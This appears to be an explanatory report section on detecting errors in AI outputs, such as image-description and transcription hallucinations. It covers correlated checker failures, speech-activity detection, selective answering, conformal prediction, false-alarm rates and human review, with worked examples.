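A second model can catch an error that the first one makes every time, if it doesn't make the same error. Suppose two models each overlook 20% of errors. If their failures are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If they fail on the same cases, 20% get past both, so the second model catches nothing the first one missed, and their agreement gives false reassurance.

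In *DetailVerifyBench*, one of Gemini's descriptions listed the Safari browser's icon among those at the bottom of a Mac screen, where it usually is but in this case wasn't. Most of the other models failed to mark the mistake. Models from different companies train on similar pictures and text, so they can learn similar associations. Different speech recognisers also insert some of the same phrases when nobody said them, such as "thank you", so two matching transcripts are weak evidence that someone said it.

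A checker with a narrower task may be more independent. Song and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, use a separate small model to locate each thing mentioned in an answer about a medical image, along with an alternative that shouldn't overlap with it. If an answer mentions fluid in the left lung, for instance, the alternative could be fluid in the right lung. If the checker marks the same place for both, it hasn't really found either. The checker can still be wrong, but it marks a specific place in the image that a doctor can examine.

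### Checking transcripts for silence and stock phrases

A speech-activity detector is a small program that labels each short slice of a recording as speech or non-speech. A transcription service can use one to remove silent stretches before the recogniser processes them, or to delete words whose timestamps fall where nobody was speaking. This targets the sentences Whisper outputs during pauses. The detector won't help if a radio is playing in the background, and a strict setting can delete a quiet speaker's words.

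A service can also search for phrases that speech recognisers are known to invent. Only 54% of Whisper's outputs on voice-free recordings exactly matched a phrase on Zolkepli's list. Deleting every match would also remove "thank you for watching" when someone had said it.

The two checks can be combined. Suppose the detector catches 90% of inventions, the list catches 54%, and their failures are independent. Deleting text that either one flags would remove 95% of inventions, compared with 49% if both must flag it, but would also delete more real speech. Neither check would catch "hydroxyzine" written for "hydralazine", because someone was speaking and the wrong word is a real drug.

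### Answering only some of the questions

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration isn't enough to find the errors, because a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

If the scores do help to separate right answers from wrong ones, a service can withhold the least certain answers. This is called selective answering. Here is an invented example with 1,000 photographs of medicine labels:

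| Answers given | Wrong answers among them | Error rate | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |

Withholding 200 answers halves the error rate, but 140 of them were right. An app may also withhold answers most often from blind people, who have the fewest other ways to read a label, because their photographs are more likely to be blurred or badly framed.

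Farquhar and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and the share of claims kept, using 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written. They turned each claim into questions, had the model answer each question three more times, and used semantic entropy to decide which claims to reject. This gave higher accuracy than two ways of asking GPT-4 to check itself, as long as the system kept more than 80% of the claims. When it rejected more, one of the self-checking methods was slightly more accurate.

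### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set includes the right answer:

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\geq 1-\alpha$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the right answer, $C(X)$ is the set, and $\alpha$ is the error rate the service will accept. The service first needs examples with known answers. Suppose it has 99 photographs of recipes and chooses $\alpha=0.1$. For each photograph, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It then sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the cutoff, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

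If the cutoff is 0.85, the set for a new recipe includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "teaspoon", 0.20 to "tablespoon" and 0.10 to "cup", the set contains "teaspoon" and "tablespoon", so the cook knows to check the card.

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the examples. A clinic that sets its cutoff using American recordings can't rely on it for British ones. The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. If the model gives "teaspoon" a probability of 0.98 for a card that calls for a tablespoon, the set contains only the wrong answer. The method allows such misses in up to 10% of cases, and they could all be unusual recipes.

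### Why most alarms are false

Errors are rare in many uses, which makes even a good check produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 140 of 10,000 transcript segments contain an error, about the rate of invented text for Whisper in 2023. A check catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct segments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 126 | 14 | 140 |
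| Correct | 986 | 8,874 | 9,860 |
| Total | 1,112 | 8,888 | 10,000 |

Only 126 of the 1,112 alarms are real, or about 11%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the segments has errors, and the check flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the correct ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

When errors are this rare, reducing false flags helps far more than catching more errors. Lowering the false-flag rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of flags that are real errors to 56%, while catching every error without reducing false flags would raise it only to 12%.

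The check still saves a lot of work. A reviewer listens to 1,112 segments instead of 10,000, and only 14 of the remaining 8,888 contain an error. At 30 seconds per flagged segment, the review takes a little over nine hours, and the reviewer finds a real error about every four and a half minutes.

A check this good would outperform those described above. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of errors while flagging 10% of right answers requires an AUROC of about 0.97. At 0.79, the average for semantic entropy on text, a check with the same false-flag rate would catch only about 44% of errors. Of its 1,048 flags, 62 would mark real errors, and another 78 errors would go unflagged.

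### How well do people catch the rest?

Someone has to decide whether each alarm is real. Ontario's guidelines likewise leave it to doctors to check a scribe's notes, yet Raka and colleagues found that published research doesn't show whether clinicians catch the errors in such notes. Some indirect evidence comes from people whose job was to find mistakes, though they worked under a system of incentives and checks that a doctor with 20 notes to sign doesn't have. The company that corrected the descriptions for *DetailVerifyBench* charged 17 yuan for a description with errors and 12 yuan for one without, partly to encourage thorough checking. Annotators also checked one another's work, and any batch that scored below 97% in the final inspection went back for revision.

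People also make mistakes even when they know where to look. In the FREAK test of altered pictures, each question pointed students to the relevant detail, but they answered 86.7% correctly. Reviewers may agree too readily with an alarm, as the clinicians in the study by Fox and colleagues may have done. If reviewers wrongly "corrected" 2% of the 986 false alarms above, they would add about 20 errors, more than the 14 the check missed.

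Reviewers could listen to a flagged segment and write down the words before reading the transcript, so that its fluent wording can't influence what they hear. This takes longer and wouldn't be feasible for 10,000 segments, but it is for 1,112. A hospital could also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the flagged segments. However, models were much better at marking planted errors than real ones. If the same is true of people, reviewers will catch a smaller share of real errors than the test suggests.
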